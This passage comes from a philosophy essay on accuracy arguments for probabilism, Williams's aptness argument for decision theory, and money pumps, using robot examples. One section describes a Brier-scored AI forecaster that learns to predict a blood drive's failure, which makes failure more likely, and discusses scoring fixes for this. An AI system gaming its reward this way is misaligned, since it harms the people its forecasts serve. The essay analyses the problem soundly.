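Carr thinks that this way of judging credences gives the right verdicts, but that nobody has explained why it matters. Her main example involves a self-fulfilling forecast, unlike the robot's, which is self-defeating. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you'll manage it. You are then certain to be exactly right if your credence is 0 or 1, and certain not to be otherwise. An agent whose goal was accuracy would therefore have to pick 0 or 1. Yet the teacher's information supports success no more than failure, and Carr finds it strange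 that the same evidence could support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. She concludes that a credence of 0.5 can be rational, so rational belief can't consist in making yourself as accurate as possible.

In ordinary decision theory, one option dominates another if choosing it would lead to a better outcome however things outside the agent's control turn out. In Joyce's argument, one set of credences dominates another if it is closer to the truth in every possible world, including worlds where nobody has those credences. The two relations match when credences don't affect what they are about, but they differ for the robot. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would score 0.125 in a world where p is false, but the robot never has them in such a world, because having them makes p true. If its goal were accuracy, it would have no reason to care about that score.

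The altered notion can also allow beliefs that guarantee the robot is wrong about itself. Suppose the robot is certain that the lift works and also certain that it doesn't believe the lift works. Having the first belief makes the second false. But both would be accurate in a world where the lift works and the robot doesn't believe it does, so Joyce's kind of dominance doesn't rule the pair out, and the robot could still be coherent.

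Carr presents the choice as a dilemma. If we keep ordinary dominance, we can still give the attractive explanation that rational belief aims at the truth, but we lose probabilism in cases like the robot's. The altered notion preserves probabilism at the expense of that explanation, because we can no longer say that the beliefs it recommends would get you closer to the truth. She chooses the altered notion, but says that it must itself be justified before it can justify probabilism.

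Konek and Levinstein have at least part of an answer. We can ask how well a map of London fits London without supposing that anyone in London owns a copy, and we can ask how well a set of credences fits a world where nobody has them. Accuracy is then a standard of correctness for beliefs rather than a goal to promote, and treating truth as a standard was more plausible anyway. But this doesn't explain why an agent should care about meeting the standard when missing it would leave the agent better informed. No similar answer seems available for intentions, because an intention is supposed to change the world.

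### Why an agent would want accurate credences

An agent that acts has a more ordinary reason to care about accuracy. It makes better decisions when its credences are closer to the truth. In 1989, M. J. Schervish proved a theorem that makes this connection exact.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise. A seller picks a price q uniformly at random between $0 and $1, and the robot buys the ticket if q is below its credence x. We can measure the robot's loss by comparing its decision with the best one it could have made had it known whether p was true.

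If p is true, buying is always right. The robot goes wrong when the price is x or more, because it then turns down a ticket worth $1 and misses a profit of 1 − q. Its average loss over all the prices is

∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)²/2

If p is false, the ticket is worthless. The robot goes wrong when the price is below x, because it then throws away q. Its average loss is

∫₀ˣ q dq = x²/2

In both cases the loss is half the squared gap between the credence and the truth value. With a credence of 0.6, the robot loses 8 cents on average if p is true and 18 cents if it is false. The gap is squared because a worse credence leads the robot to make more wrong decisions, and the additional ones cost more.

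Buying a ticket can represent almost any choice between two options. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means a loss of 1 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home means a loss of 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5, so the decision is like whether to buy a ticket priced at 2/5. Before she knows which decisions she will face, she can give each threshold q a weight m(q) that reflects how likely she is to face a decision with that threshold and how much would be at stake. Her expected losses from credence x are then the same two integrals as before, with each integrand multiplied by m(q). If every threshold gets some weight, the result is a strictly proper score, which the accuracy argument needs. Equal weights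 give the Brier score. Weights of 1/(q(1 − q)), which are largest near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy.

This helps explain why we should add up squared gaps instead of plain ones, which the accuracy argument had trouble justifying. No choice of weights produces the plain-gap score. The weight at each threshold q would have to be 1/(1 − q) to give a loss of 1 − x when p is true, and 1/q to give a loss of x when p is false. These are equal only at q = 0.5. So an agent that wants accuracy for the sake of its decisions has a reason to reject the plain-gap score, and that reason doesn't depend on any intuition about what accuracy is.

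It also means that different agents should measure accuracy differently. Levinstein gives the example of his credence that his house will burn down in the next year. Whether it is 0.01 or 0.0001 matters a great deal because it affects how much insurance he will buy, but a change from one in a million to one in ten million would affect practically nothing he does.

The calculation for the robot didn't assume that its credences were coherent. If it has credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, and uses them to buy tickets on each at random prices, its average loss is 17 cents if p is true and 37 cents if p is false. Coherent credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would reduce those losses to 16 and 36 cents. This is a practical version of Joyce's argument, and it doesn't need a bookmaker trying to exploit the robot. It does need the robot to buy whenever the price is below its credence. That rule is a small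 piece of expected utility theory, so someone who rejected the theory could reject the rule.

Levinstein assumes from the start that the agent has coherent credences and maximises expected utility, rather than arguing for coherence in this way. His reason is that the agent would otherwise be open to a Dutch book. So his account can explain why such an agent would value accuracy, but it can't show that an AI system has to become such an agent. He also assumes, for simplicity, that the agent's credences have no effect on the events they are about, so his account explains why accuracy is useful in the ordinary case but doesn't address the cases of the robot and Emily.

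### Explaining rational belief by rational action

The view that a credence is rational because having it serves the agent's goals threatens to be circular, as Skipper explains in *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality*. Charlie has eaten soap many times, and it has always tasted terrible. He is still certain that the next bar will be delicious, so he eats it. In one sense this is rational, given what he believes, but in another sense it is irrational because the belief itself is irrational. In this second sense, a rational action is one that maximises expected utility according to the credences that it is rational to have. If the rational credences are in turn those with the highest expected utility, we must already know which credences are rational in order to calculate that expected utility.

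Taking credences one at a time doesn't help, because it leads to an infinite regress. To find the rational credence in p, we would need rational credences about the results of having each possible credence in p. To find those, we would need rational credences about the results of having those credences, and so on.

Skipper says the objection is to an explanation, not to every argument from action to belief. A Dutch book argument can still draw a conclusion about credences from a claim about which bets it is rational to accept, because we can learn about a cause from its effects without thinking that the effects explain the cause. Levinstein's use of Schervish's theorem avoids the objection for the same reason if it only describes how a rational agent would value its credences. It would be circular if it were supposed to explain what makes those credences rational.

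Skipper's own solution begins with evidential probability, the degree to which the evidence supports a proposition, which he takes to be a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone ought to believe. Rational credences are then those with the highest expected utility according to the evidential probabilities, and rational actions are those with the highest expected utility according to the rational credences. This removes the circularity, but it lets an agent's goals affect what it is rational for the agent to believe, and an Emily who cared only about accuracy would apparently have to take the bribe after all. It also doesn't provide a new argument for probabilism. Skipper doesn't assume that evidential probabilities obey the axioms, and if they don't, it is hard to see why credences based on them should.

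### Forecasters that learn from their scores

For an AI forecaster, the difference between states and acts depends on how developers train it. Suppose a hospital trains a system to forecast whether its blood drives will reach their targets. The hospital publishes each forecast before the drive and afterwards rewards the system according to its Brier score. An optimistic forecast attracts volunteers, so a forecast of y makes the chance of reaching the target 0.2 + 0.5y.

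Only a forecast of 0.4 is still correct after publication, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Its expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. A forecast of 0 has a lower expected penalty, 0.2, because it makes the drive likely to fail, and a likely failure is easier to predict than a drive that could go either way. In general, the expected penalty for a forecast of y is 0.2 + 0.1y, so the system does best by announcing that the drive is certain to fail, which halves the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2. Training that reinforces forecasts that earned good scores is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the system doesn't want the drive to fail.

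Machine-learning researchers call predictions of this kind performative. The Brier score and every other strictly proper score, in their usual form, reward honest forecasts only when the forecast can't affect the result. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors found that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence on the result is limited, a score can be chosen that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to one that is still correct after publication. They also found that no score can do this for questions with three or more possible answers.

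Schervish's weights show how the yes-or-no fix works. Let the weight at threshold q be e^(kq), and add a fixed penalty for failure so that, at any forecast y, failure is penalised by e^(ky)/k more than success. The best forecast for the blood drive is then 0.4 + 1/k. With k at 20, the system forecasts 0.45 and the true chance is 0.425, which is much better than forecasting 0. However, the weights now run from 1 at q = 0 to about 485 million at q = 1, so a system whose forecasts were all low would have almost no incentive to get them right. The score also penalises failure more than success at every forecast, which gives the system an incentive to help the drive succeed. That could be a problem if the system had some way to influence the drive other than by forecasting.

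The hospital could instead stop rewarding the system for what its forecasts bring about. It could record how often drives succeed, train the system to predict those records as if they were fixed facts, publish the new forecast, and repeat. After a forecast of 0.3, the success rate would be 0.35. The next forecast would then be 0.35 and the next success rate 0.375, with both approaching 0.4 over time. This is close to judging credences as Konek and Levinstein do, by their fit to the world as it is, and it has the same weakness. If the forecast were about the lift, and the technician serviced the lift only when the forecast was below 0.5, the forecasts would never settle. After a forecast of 0.3 the lift would work every time, so the next forecast would be 1. The lift would then break every time, so the following forecast would be 0.

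## An agent whose instrumental desires are scored against its intrinsic ones

Desire has no obvious counterpart to truth, because a desire can go unsatisfied without being defective. This is clearest for intrinsic desires, where the agent wants something for its own sake. Instrumental desires, where the agent wants something for what it would bring about, seem different. Suppose the courier robot wants to cross a bridge only to get the blood samples to the laboratory early. If the bridge is closed, that desire is mistaken by the standard of what the robot itself cares about.

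Williams (2023), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, uses this idea to build a counterpart of the accuracy argument. His example is a deep massage. It hurts, so he doesn't want it for its own sake, but he pays for it because it is good for his posture and health. He proposes that an agent's intrinsic desires determine how strong its instrumental desires should be. He argues that if the instrumental desires don't fit the pattern of expected utility, one particular alternative set of desires would be closer to correct whatever the facts are.

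### Actual value

Williams starts with a function M that assigns a number to each complete way the world could be, measuring how much the agent wants it for its own sake. Suppose the robot's M is 10 if the samples arrive early, 4 if they arrive on time and 0 if they don't arrive. The bridge gets them there early if it is open and not at all if it is closed. The tunnel gets them there on time either way.

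The next step comes from the philosopher Andrew Bacon. He defines the actual value of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent took it. Write f(A, w) for the world that would have come about if the agent had done A, given the facts in world w. The actual value of A in w is then

v_A(w) = M(f(A, w))

The bridge has an actual value of 10 if it is open, even if the robot takes the tunnel that day, and 0 if it is closed. The tunnel has an actual value of 4 in both cases.

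This definition assumes that exactly one outcome would have resulted. Suppose the robot takes the tunnel, and the bridge has a gate that opens at random half the time when something approaches. There seems to be no fact about whether the gate would have opened. Williams is willing to say that it is indeterminate which of the two possibilities is actual, and that an agent can still have some credence in each. Another definition averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, which gives the bridge an actual value of 5. Williams's argument works with either definition, but the two support slightly different versions of decision theory.

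### Scoring desires

A desire is perfectly apt if its strength equals the actual value of its object. Writing u(A) for how strongly the agent wants A, the inaptness of a set of desires in world w is the sum of the squared gaps:

inaptness of u in w = Σ (u(A) − v_A(w))²

This is the Brier score with desires in place of credences and actual values in place of truth values.

Suppose the robot wants the bridge to degree 5 and overrates the tunnel, wanting it to degree 6 when it is worth 4 whatever happens. Its inaptness is (5 − 10)² + (6 − 4)² = 29 if the bridge is open, and (5 − 0)² + (6 − 4)² = 29 if the bridge is closed. Desires of 5 and 4 would score 25 in both cases, so the robot's desires are dominated.

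This result and the one for credences both follow from a theorem by de Finetti. Each possible world has a list of the numbers that the agent's attitudes would have to match there. Here the lists are (10, 4) and (0, 4). If the agent's own list is not a weighted average of these, then some weighted average is closer to every one of them, in squared distance, than the agent's list is. The geometric proof for credences doesn't depend on truth values being 0 and 1, so it works for any numbers.

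If we plot desire for the bridge along the bottom and desire for the tunnel up the side, the two lists are the ends of a horizontal line segment at height 4. The point (5, 6) is two units above the segment. Moving down to (5, 4) reduces the squared distance to both ends by 4. No point on the segment dominates any other, since moving towards one end means moving away from the other.

To avoid being dominated, then, an agent's desires must have the form

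u(A) = Σ λ_w v_A(w)

where the weights λ_w are at least 0 and sum to 1. This is a formula for expected value that uses the weights as probabilities. Bacon showed that if the weights are the agent's own credences, the formula is equivalent to

u(A) = Σ c(if the agent did A, w would result) × M(w)

which is the basic equation of causal decision theory, in the version that Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed. The probabilities in it are the agent's credences about what the option would lead to.

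### Whose probabilities?

The theorem doesn't show that the weights are the agent's credences. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.5 that the bridge is open, but its desires for the bridge and tunnel are 9 and 4. These desires are undominated because they result from a weight of 0.9 on the bridge being open. Desires of 5 and 4 would be more apt if the bridge is closed, scoring 25 instead of 81, but less apt if it is open, scoring 25 instead of 1.

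The mismatch can affect what the robot does. Suppose the tunnel were worth 6. Desires of 9 for the bridge and 6 for the tunnel would also be undominated, and a robot with those desires would take the bridge, even though the bridge is worth only 5 by its own credences.

By the robot's own credences, desires of 5 and 4 have an expected inaptness of 25, compared with 41 for desires of 9 and 4. But using this comparison to favour 5 and 4 assumes that the robot should minimise an expected penalty, and the argument was supposed to establish a rule of that kind without assuming one.

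Williams prefers to argue from what credences are. An agent has a certain credence only if that credence plays the right role in its psychology, which includes weighting outcomes when the agent decides what to do. In a perfectly coherent agent the λs play that role, so they are its credences. On this view, a robot that always plans as if the bridge were 90% likely to be open has a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is open, even if the robot reports a different number.

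This is plausible for agents whose beliefs are visible only through their choices, but an AI system can use one probability to represent its evidence and another to plan. Suppose one module estimates from camera images and maintenance records that the probability that the bridge is open is 0.5, while a separate planner uses 0.9. The first number responds to evidence and the second guides action, but a credence is supposed to do both. If the robot's credence is 0.9, its desires fit its beliefs, and its only fault is ignoring its evidence. If its credence is 0.5, its desires don't fit its beliefs, but the theorem doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. Williams could say that such a robot isn't perfectly coherent. That seems right, but it's the claim we wanted an argument for.

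### Scoring beliefs and desires together

In an appendix, Williams gives a second answer that doesn't depend on what credences are. He puts the agent's credences and desires in a single list and adds the inaccuracy of the credences to the inaptness of the desires. For the robot, the list to match is (1, 0, 10, 4) if the bridge is open and (0, 1, 0, 4) if it is closed. The first two numbers are the truth values of "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed".

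De Finetti's theorem now requires the same weights for the whole list. The robot's credences require weights of 0.5 and 0.5, while its desires of 9 and 4 require weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the combination is dominated. The nearest undominated combination has credences of about 0.89 and 0.11 and desires of about 8.92 and 4. This combination lowers the total score from 1.5 to 1.19 if the bridge is open, and from 81.5 to 81.19 if the bridge is closed.

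This repair is odd because the robot has no new evidence about the bridge, yet its credence rises from 0.5 to 0.89 while its desire hardly changes. The sensible repair would be to keep the credence at 0.5 and lower the desire to 5, but that combination scores 25.5 if the bridge is open, so it doesn't dominate the original. Every coherent combination that does dominate the original has a credence of about 0.88 or 0.89 that the bridge is open.

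A dominance argument requires only that a better alternative exists, not that the agent should adopt it. Still, we wanted to know why it is irrational for the robot to want the bridge so much while thinking it might well be closed. The explanation here is that the robot would score better if it believed what suited its desires, which is strange.

The repair also depends on the units for desire, which are arbitrary. Here is the same robot with its desires and values expressed in three different units:

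| Value of the open bridge | Robot's desire for the bridge | Credence after the nearest repair | Desire after the nearest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.89 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

Large numbers for desire favour changing the belief to fit the desire, and small numbers favour changing the desire to fit the belief. Williams recognises that this is a problem, because multiplying all the numbers for desires and values by k multiplies the inaptness by k² but leaves the inaccuracy the same, so a change of units can reverse which of two combinations scores better. He says this would be devastating unless gaps between credences can be compared in size with gaps between desires. If they can, changing the units for desire means changing the units for credence too, and the same combination still scores better.

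He thinks we make such comparisons easily. His credence that a coin will land heads 1,000 times in a row differs only slightly from his credence that it will do so 1,001 times. That difference seems much smaller than the one between how much he wants health and riches and how much he wants a poke in the eye with a stick. But extreme cases like this don't give us anything close to an exchange rate, and it is unclear what would determine one for a robot.

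Without an exchange rate, Williams can still say that the robot's combination is dominated at every possible rate, but no single alternative dominates it at all of them. The robot's credences are undominated on their own, so any change to them makes them less accurate in some world. If inaptness counts for little enough, that loss of accuracy outweighs any gain in aptness. Changing only the desires doesn't help either, because they are also undominated on their own.

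Williams concludes with an argument by cases. If attitudes are defined by their roles, his first answer works. If they aren't, there is no obvious reason to reject the comparisons his second answer needs. The two-module robot is a problem for the first case, because the role of a credence can be split between two states. In the second case, the comparisons might exist but would not remove the odd repair.

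### Why closeness to actual value should matter

Williams doesn't expect to convince a determined sceptic about aptness. He admits that he takes the notion seriously largely because it gives an attractive explanation of why agents should be coherent. But he does try to show, in stages, that it isn't ad hoc.

He first claims that instrumental desires are best when they match actual values. An agent with such desires picks the option that leads to the outcome it likes best. He then claims that instrumental desires are better the closer they are to actual values. If two options differ in actual value by x, and the agent's desire for each is off by less than x/2, the agent makes the right choice. When the bridge is open, for example, the routes differ by 6, so the robot chooses correctly if both its desires are off by less than 3.

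However, desires that are more apt in every outcome can still leave the agent worse off in some. The robot with desires of 5 and 6 takes the tunnel and gets 4. With the more apt desires of 5 and 4, it would take the bridge, and it would get nothing if the bridge is closed. In this respect, aptness dominance is weaker than a Dutch book or a money pump, where the agent is certain to lose by its own standards.

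The practical case for aptness has to average over many choices, as Schervish's theorem does for credences. Suppose the robot wants the tunnel to degree 6 although it is worth 4, and it has to choose between the tunnel and some other route whose value it judges correctly. It goes wrong when the other route is worth between 4 and 6, because it then takes the tunnel and loses the difference. If the other route's value q is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, the average loss is proportional to

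∫₄⁶ (q − 4) dq = 2

which is half the squared gap of 2² between the desire and the actual value. Williams gives a general version of this calculation and notes that other assumptions about q lead to other measures. He has no special reason to think that every value of q is equally likely.

He also points out that the calculation covers only one mistaken desire at a time. If two desires are mistaken, the agent might have to choose between the two options it misjudges, and he leaves that case for future work. The choice between the bridge and the tunnel is such a case. The robot's desire for the bridge is 5 while the bridge's actual value is 10 or 0, and its desire for the tunnel is also wrong. When the bridge is closed, the two mistakes happen to produce the right choice.

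### A cautious robot

The choice of measure matters more when the robot is averse to risk. Suppose a shuttle bus runs only when the bridge is closed, and is worth 10 then and nothing otherwise. If the robot has a credence of 0.5 that the bridge is open, the bridge and the shuttle each have an expected value of 5. A risk-averse robot might still prefer the tunnel, which is certain to be worth 4.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, from *Risk and Rationality* (2013), allows this. An agent values an option by taking the value of its worst possible result and adding the possible improvement multiplied by a function of that improvement's probability. If the function squares the probability, the bridge and the shuttle are each worth 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, so the robot takes the tunnel.

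Williams notes that his result excludes Buchak's theory. The cautious robot's desires of 2.5, 2.5 and 4 have an inaptness of 7.5² + 2.5² = 62.5 whether or not the bridge is open. Desires of 5, 5 and 4 would score 50. In fact no undominated desires rank the tunnel first. If the weight on the bridge being open is λ, the bridge is worth 10λ and the shuttle 10 − 10λ, and one of these is always at least 5. (Without the shuttle, the theorem alone couldn't catch the cautious robot. Desires of 2.5 for the bridge and 4 for the tunnel are undominated, and they are the same as those of a pessimist who thinks the bridge is 25% likely to be open.)

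But this depends on how we measure inaptness. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, the cautious desires score 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 in both cases, and so do desires of 5, 5 and 4. By this measure, which the cautious robot could accept, its desires are no worse than the alternative.

To exclude such measures, Williams proposes three constraints. Inaptness should be a sum over the individual desires, vary continuously with them, and pass a "Calibration Test". A measure passes the test if an agent that has to want every option on some list to the same degree does best by wanting each to a degree equal to the average of their actual values.

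In *Consequences of Calibration* (2023), Williams and Pettigrew show the corresponding result for credences, that any additive, continuous measure of accuracy that passes the test is strictly proper. Extending it to desires takes some further technical assumptions, because actual values can be any number, not just 0 or 1. Any of the Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared distance, would support the dominance argument. According to *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), the additive members of this family are exactly the additive, continuous and strictly proper scores.

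Either the bridge has an actual value of 10 and the shuttle 0, or the reverse, so their average is 5 whatever happens. By the Calibration Test, the cautious robot ought to want both to degree 5, but the robot wants both to degree 2.5. Someone who thinks caution is rational will reject the test for this reason. The plain-gap measure fails the test because it rates 2.5 as good as 5.

In *Accuracy Uncomposed* (2017), Levinstein raised a related worry about accuracy, in reply to an earlier proposal of Pettigrew's. He argued that if it is good for credences to be calibrated, the value of accuracy should explain why, so calibration can't be used to justify the measure of accuracy. Williams and Pettigrew say that their test answers or avoids the problems with earlier appeals to calibration. Even if they are right about credences, Williams's argument about desires is convincing only to the extent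 that instrumental desires are just estimates. An estimate should arguably aim for the average, and it is natural to think of a credence as an estimate of a truth value, as Joyce does. It is less natural to think of a desire for a gamble as just an estimate of what the gamble will pay, because on a theory like Buchak's the desire also reflects how much weight the agent gives to the worst case.

### Evidential decision theory

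The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed evidential decision theory, a rival to causal decision theory. On Jeffrey's theory, an option's value is how good the agent would expect things to be if it learned that it had chosen that option. The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

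Evidential theory values taking one box at 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 (in thousands of dollars) and taking both at 0.01 × 1,000 + 1 = 11. But the actual values are 1,000 and 1,001 if the closed box is full, and 0 and 1 if it is empty. Taking both boxes is worth 1 more in each case, so it must be worth 1 more in any weighted average of the two cases. The evidential agent's desires are therefore dominated. Their inaptness is 980,200 whether or not the box is full, while desires of 500 and 501 would have an inaptness of 500,000 in both cases.

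A supporter of evidential decision theory has little reason to be troubled by this. We find the actual value of taking both boxes by holding fixed what is in the closed box and asking what the agent would get. Under causal decision theory, the agent should reason in the same way, but supporters of evidential theory already reject that claim.

An evidential decision theorist might hope to run the same argument with her own definition of actual value. Bacon proved that she can't if an option's actual value has to be independent of the agent's credences, because no such quantity has Jeffrey's evidential value as its expectation. Bacon also reports Zhang's more general result that, within a very broad class of decision theories, the quantity that guides action is an expectation of something independent of the agent's credences if and only if the theory can be represented as a causal decision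 theory, in a generalised sense. The evidential decision theorist could let actual value depend on credences, but then it would no longer be a standard outside the agent's beliefs, which was what made it resemble truth.

Williams suggests a compromise, which is to define actual value by what happens if the agent does take the option, instead of what would happen if it did. The argument then supports a theory closer to evidential decision theory, though still not Jeffrey's version. So the dominance argument can be adapted to several decision theories, and to choose between them we have to decide on other grounds what actual value is. There is also disagreement about whether the theory based on what would happen should be called "causal". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues that it should, against Brian Hedden, who thinks it is different from causal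 decision theory proper, and better.

Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, find a similar conflict between evidential theory and the idea that options have objective values. They argue that if options have such values, it should always be permissible to choose one that you are certain has the highest value. Evidential theory sometimes forbids this. They rely on an argument other than Newcomb's problem, which they don't think is enough to establish the conflict. According to the abstract, one of them is inclined to give up evidential theory and the other to give up objective values. Someone who gives up objective values would probably be suspicious of actual value too, which would leave Williams's argument with nothing to measure desires against.

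### What the argument takes for granted

The function M supplies the standard, so the argument gives no grounds for criticising M itself. Even the robot that wanted above all to smash the samples could have perfectly apt instrumental desires. If a robot cared about nothing, and so wanted every option to degree 0, its desires would be perfectly apt in every possible world. Williams isn't worried that the standard varies between agents. He compares it to the view that claims about whether food is tasty are true only relative to a person. On that view, there would still be a correct credence for each person to have.

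One could replace M with an objective standard. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, could value a world by how much of each it contains. The theorem works the same way, but an agent could then be dominated just because it cared about something other than pleasure and pain. As Williams says, this would be an argument for coherently pursuing what the hedonist takes to be good, rather than for coherence alone.

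Williams also assumes that the strengths of an agent's desires are numbers, and that the differences between them are meaningful. This assumption already includes a good deal of coherence. Of any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal, so the agent's preferences must be complete, though whether rationality requires complete preferences is a separate dispute. They must also be transitive. Williams's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the robot whose preferences among the lift, the ramp and the tunnel form a cycle, even though those preferences are one of the clearest cases of practical incoherence.

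## An agent with cyclic preferences and the money pump

Williams's theorem doesn't cover cyclic preferences. The traditional argument against them is a money pump, a series of choices in which an agent follows its preferences and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

An agent can have cyclic preferences without malfunctioning. Suppose the robot ranks the routes by three criteria and, of any two routes, prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two criteria.

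| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | lift | ramp | tunnel |
| Smoothness | ramp | tunnel | lift |
| Energy use | tunnel | lift | ramp |

The lift beats the ramp on speed and energy use, the ramp beats the tunnel on speed and smoothness, and the tunnel beats the lift on smoothness and energy use. Each comparison looks sensible alone. Gustafsson (2022) mentions a cycle of this kind, among several others, in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He uses a series of money pumps to try to show that rational preferences must fit expected utility theory.

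### The simple pump

The robot prefers the lift to the ramp, the ramp to the tunnel, and the tunnel to the lift. Suppose it has a slot on the lift and some credits to spend, and a dealer offers it a slot in the tunnel in exchange for the lift slot and 1 credit. It prefers the tunnel, so it pays. The dealer then offers the ramp for the tunnel and 1 credit, and finally the lift for the ramp and 1 credit. The robot accepts both times. It now has its original lift slot and 3 fewer credits, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

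The money pump works only if the robot is willing to pay. Gustafsson assumes that an agent that strictly prefers X to Y would still prefer X if it were very slightly worse. Without this assumption, the robot could have cyclic preferences but never pay to trade, so the dealer couldn't exploit it. The dealer can ask for something other than money, as long as the robot cares about it. If the robot cares only about whole credits, the dealer can ask it to accept a small chance of having to pay one.

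### Looking ahead

The robot in the simple pump chooses myopically, treating each trade as if it were the only one. If it knows in advance that the dealer will make these three offers and then leave, it can work backwards from the last offer.

If the robot accepts the ramp at the second offer, it will pay to get the lift back at the third, and end up with the lift, 3 credits poorer. If it refuses the ramp, it will end up with the tunnel, 1 credit poorer. It prefers the tunnel to the lift, so it would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping the lift and paying 1 credit for the tunnel, and the robot takes the tunnel. It has paid once for a route it prefers to the one it had, which is an ordinary purchase.

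Gustafsson thinks a money pump is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, because anyone can lose money to a dealer who knows more than they do. So we can't object that the dealer might surprise the robot with a fourth offer.

### A pump for an agent with foresight

Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works on an agent that looks ahead. The robot again starts with the lift. The dealer has three offers, which the robot knows about, and leaves as soon as it accepts one:

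1. Keep the lift and pay 1 credit.
2. Swap the lift for the ramp, free of charge.
3. Swap the lift for the tunnel, free of charge.

If the robot refuses all three, it keeps the lift and pays nothing. Here is its reasoning, starting from the last offer:

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | tunnel | lift | accepts, because it prefers C to A |
| 2 | ramp | tunnel, by accepting offer 3 | accepts, because it prefers B to C |
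| 1 | lift, 1 credit poorer | ramp, by accepting offer 2 | accepts, because it prefers A to B, even at a cost of 1 credit |

So the robot pays 1 credit for a lift slot it already had. Its foresight causes the loss, because it pays to prevent a swap it predicts it would make.

A well-known weakness of backward reasoning is that it often requires an agent to predict what it would do after making an irrational choice, when it has little reason to trust its later choices. This pump avoids the problem because the dealing ends as soon as the robot makes a choice that the reasoning supports. Suppose the robot could rationally refuse both the first and second offers. It would then still be rational at the third and take the tunnel. Foreseeing this, it should have taken the ramp at the second offer, so at least one of the two refusals was irrational. Now suppose it could rationally refuse the first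 offer. Then the second refusal must be the irrational one, so a robot that was still rational would take the ramp. Foreseeing this, it should have paid to keep the lift. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational, and the argument never relies on what the robot would do after a mistake.

The dealer could increase the loss by first making three more offers: keep the lift for 4 credits, take the ramp for 3, or take the tunnel for 2. If an extra credit never changes the robot's ranking of two routes, the robot will pay 4 credits at once by the same reasoning. With enough offers, the dealer can charge any amount the robot is able to pay.

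Gustafsson accepts that the robot's payment is rational given its preferences, since it would otherwise end up with the ramp. He objects to the preferences themselves, which stop the robot from keeping the lift for free even though it fully understands its situation.

### What the pump takes for granted

The calculation at the third offer compares only the tunnel and the lift. It leaves out how the robot got there and what it has turned down. This relies on an assumption Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.

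He also assumes that the robot's preferences stay the same. A robot that stopped preferring the tunnel to the lift before the third offer would have no reason to pay at the first offer. But it would have escaped by giving up its cyclic preferences, so its escape doesn't defend them. He also assumes that paying 1 credit doesn't alter the ranking. If the robot preferred the lift to the ramp by less than a credit, the dealer would have to charge less.

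The argument applies even if the robot will never meet such a dealer. Gustafsson holds that preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck. This makes the argument purely normative, so it gives us no reason to predict that training or competition would remove cyclic preferences from an AI system.

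### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser picks a plan that looks good at the time and takes the first step without considering whether it will follow the plan later. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them, as in the backward reasoning above. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even when it would otherwise have chosen differently.

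A naive robot needs a rule for choosing a plan when, for every option on offer, there is another it prefers. One rule that Gustafsson considers excludes an option X only if the agent prefers some option Y both to X and to everything that X is preferred to. In the simple pump, this rule excludes buying back the lift for 3 credits, since keeping it for free is better in every respect. But it allows the robot to plan to make two trades and stop at the ramp. When the third offer comes, only the ramp and the lift remain, and the robot pays for the lift. The sophisticated robot escapes the simple pump but is caught by the upfront one. The naive robot would escape the upfront pump, because it would refuse to pay at the first offer and end up with the ramp or the tunnel.

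A resolute robot can escape both pumps, but it can escape the upfront pump only by choosing against a strict preference. There are only three ways to avoid paying. To keep the lift for free, it has to refuse the tunnel at the third offer, although it prefers the tunnel and no further offers are coming. To end up with the tunnel, it has to refuse the ramp at the second offer, although it prefers the ramp to the tunnel. To get the ramp, it has to turn down the lift for 1 credit at the first offer, although it prefers that to the ramp.

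Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's preferences, because preferences that are fully described already include everything the agent cares about, and nothing else could justify going against them. A supporter of resolute choice can reply that the plan serves the robot's ends, because by following it the robot keeps the lift without paying. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason at the first offer but not at the third. By then the robot is no longer in danger of paying, and it can have something it prefers to the lift.

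He also examines versions of resolute choice that don't involve acting against a preference. If adopting the plan changes the robot's preferences, so that it no longer wants the tunnel, then its original preferences weren't safe to act on. If adopting the plan makes the robot unable to deviate, then it had an extra option at the start, binding itself to the plan, which the pump didn't include. The dealer could arrange for that option to cost more than 1 credit.

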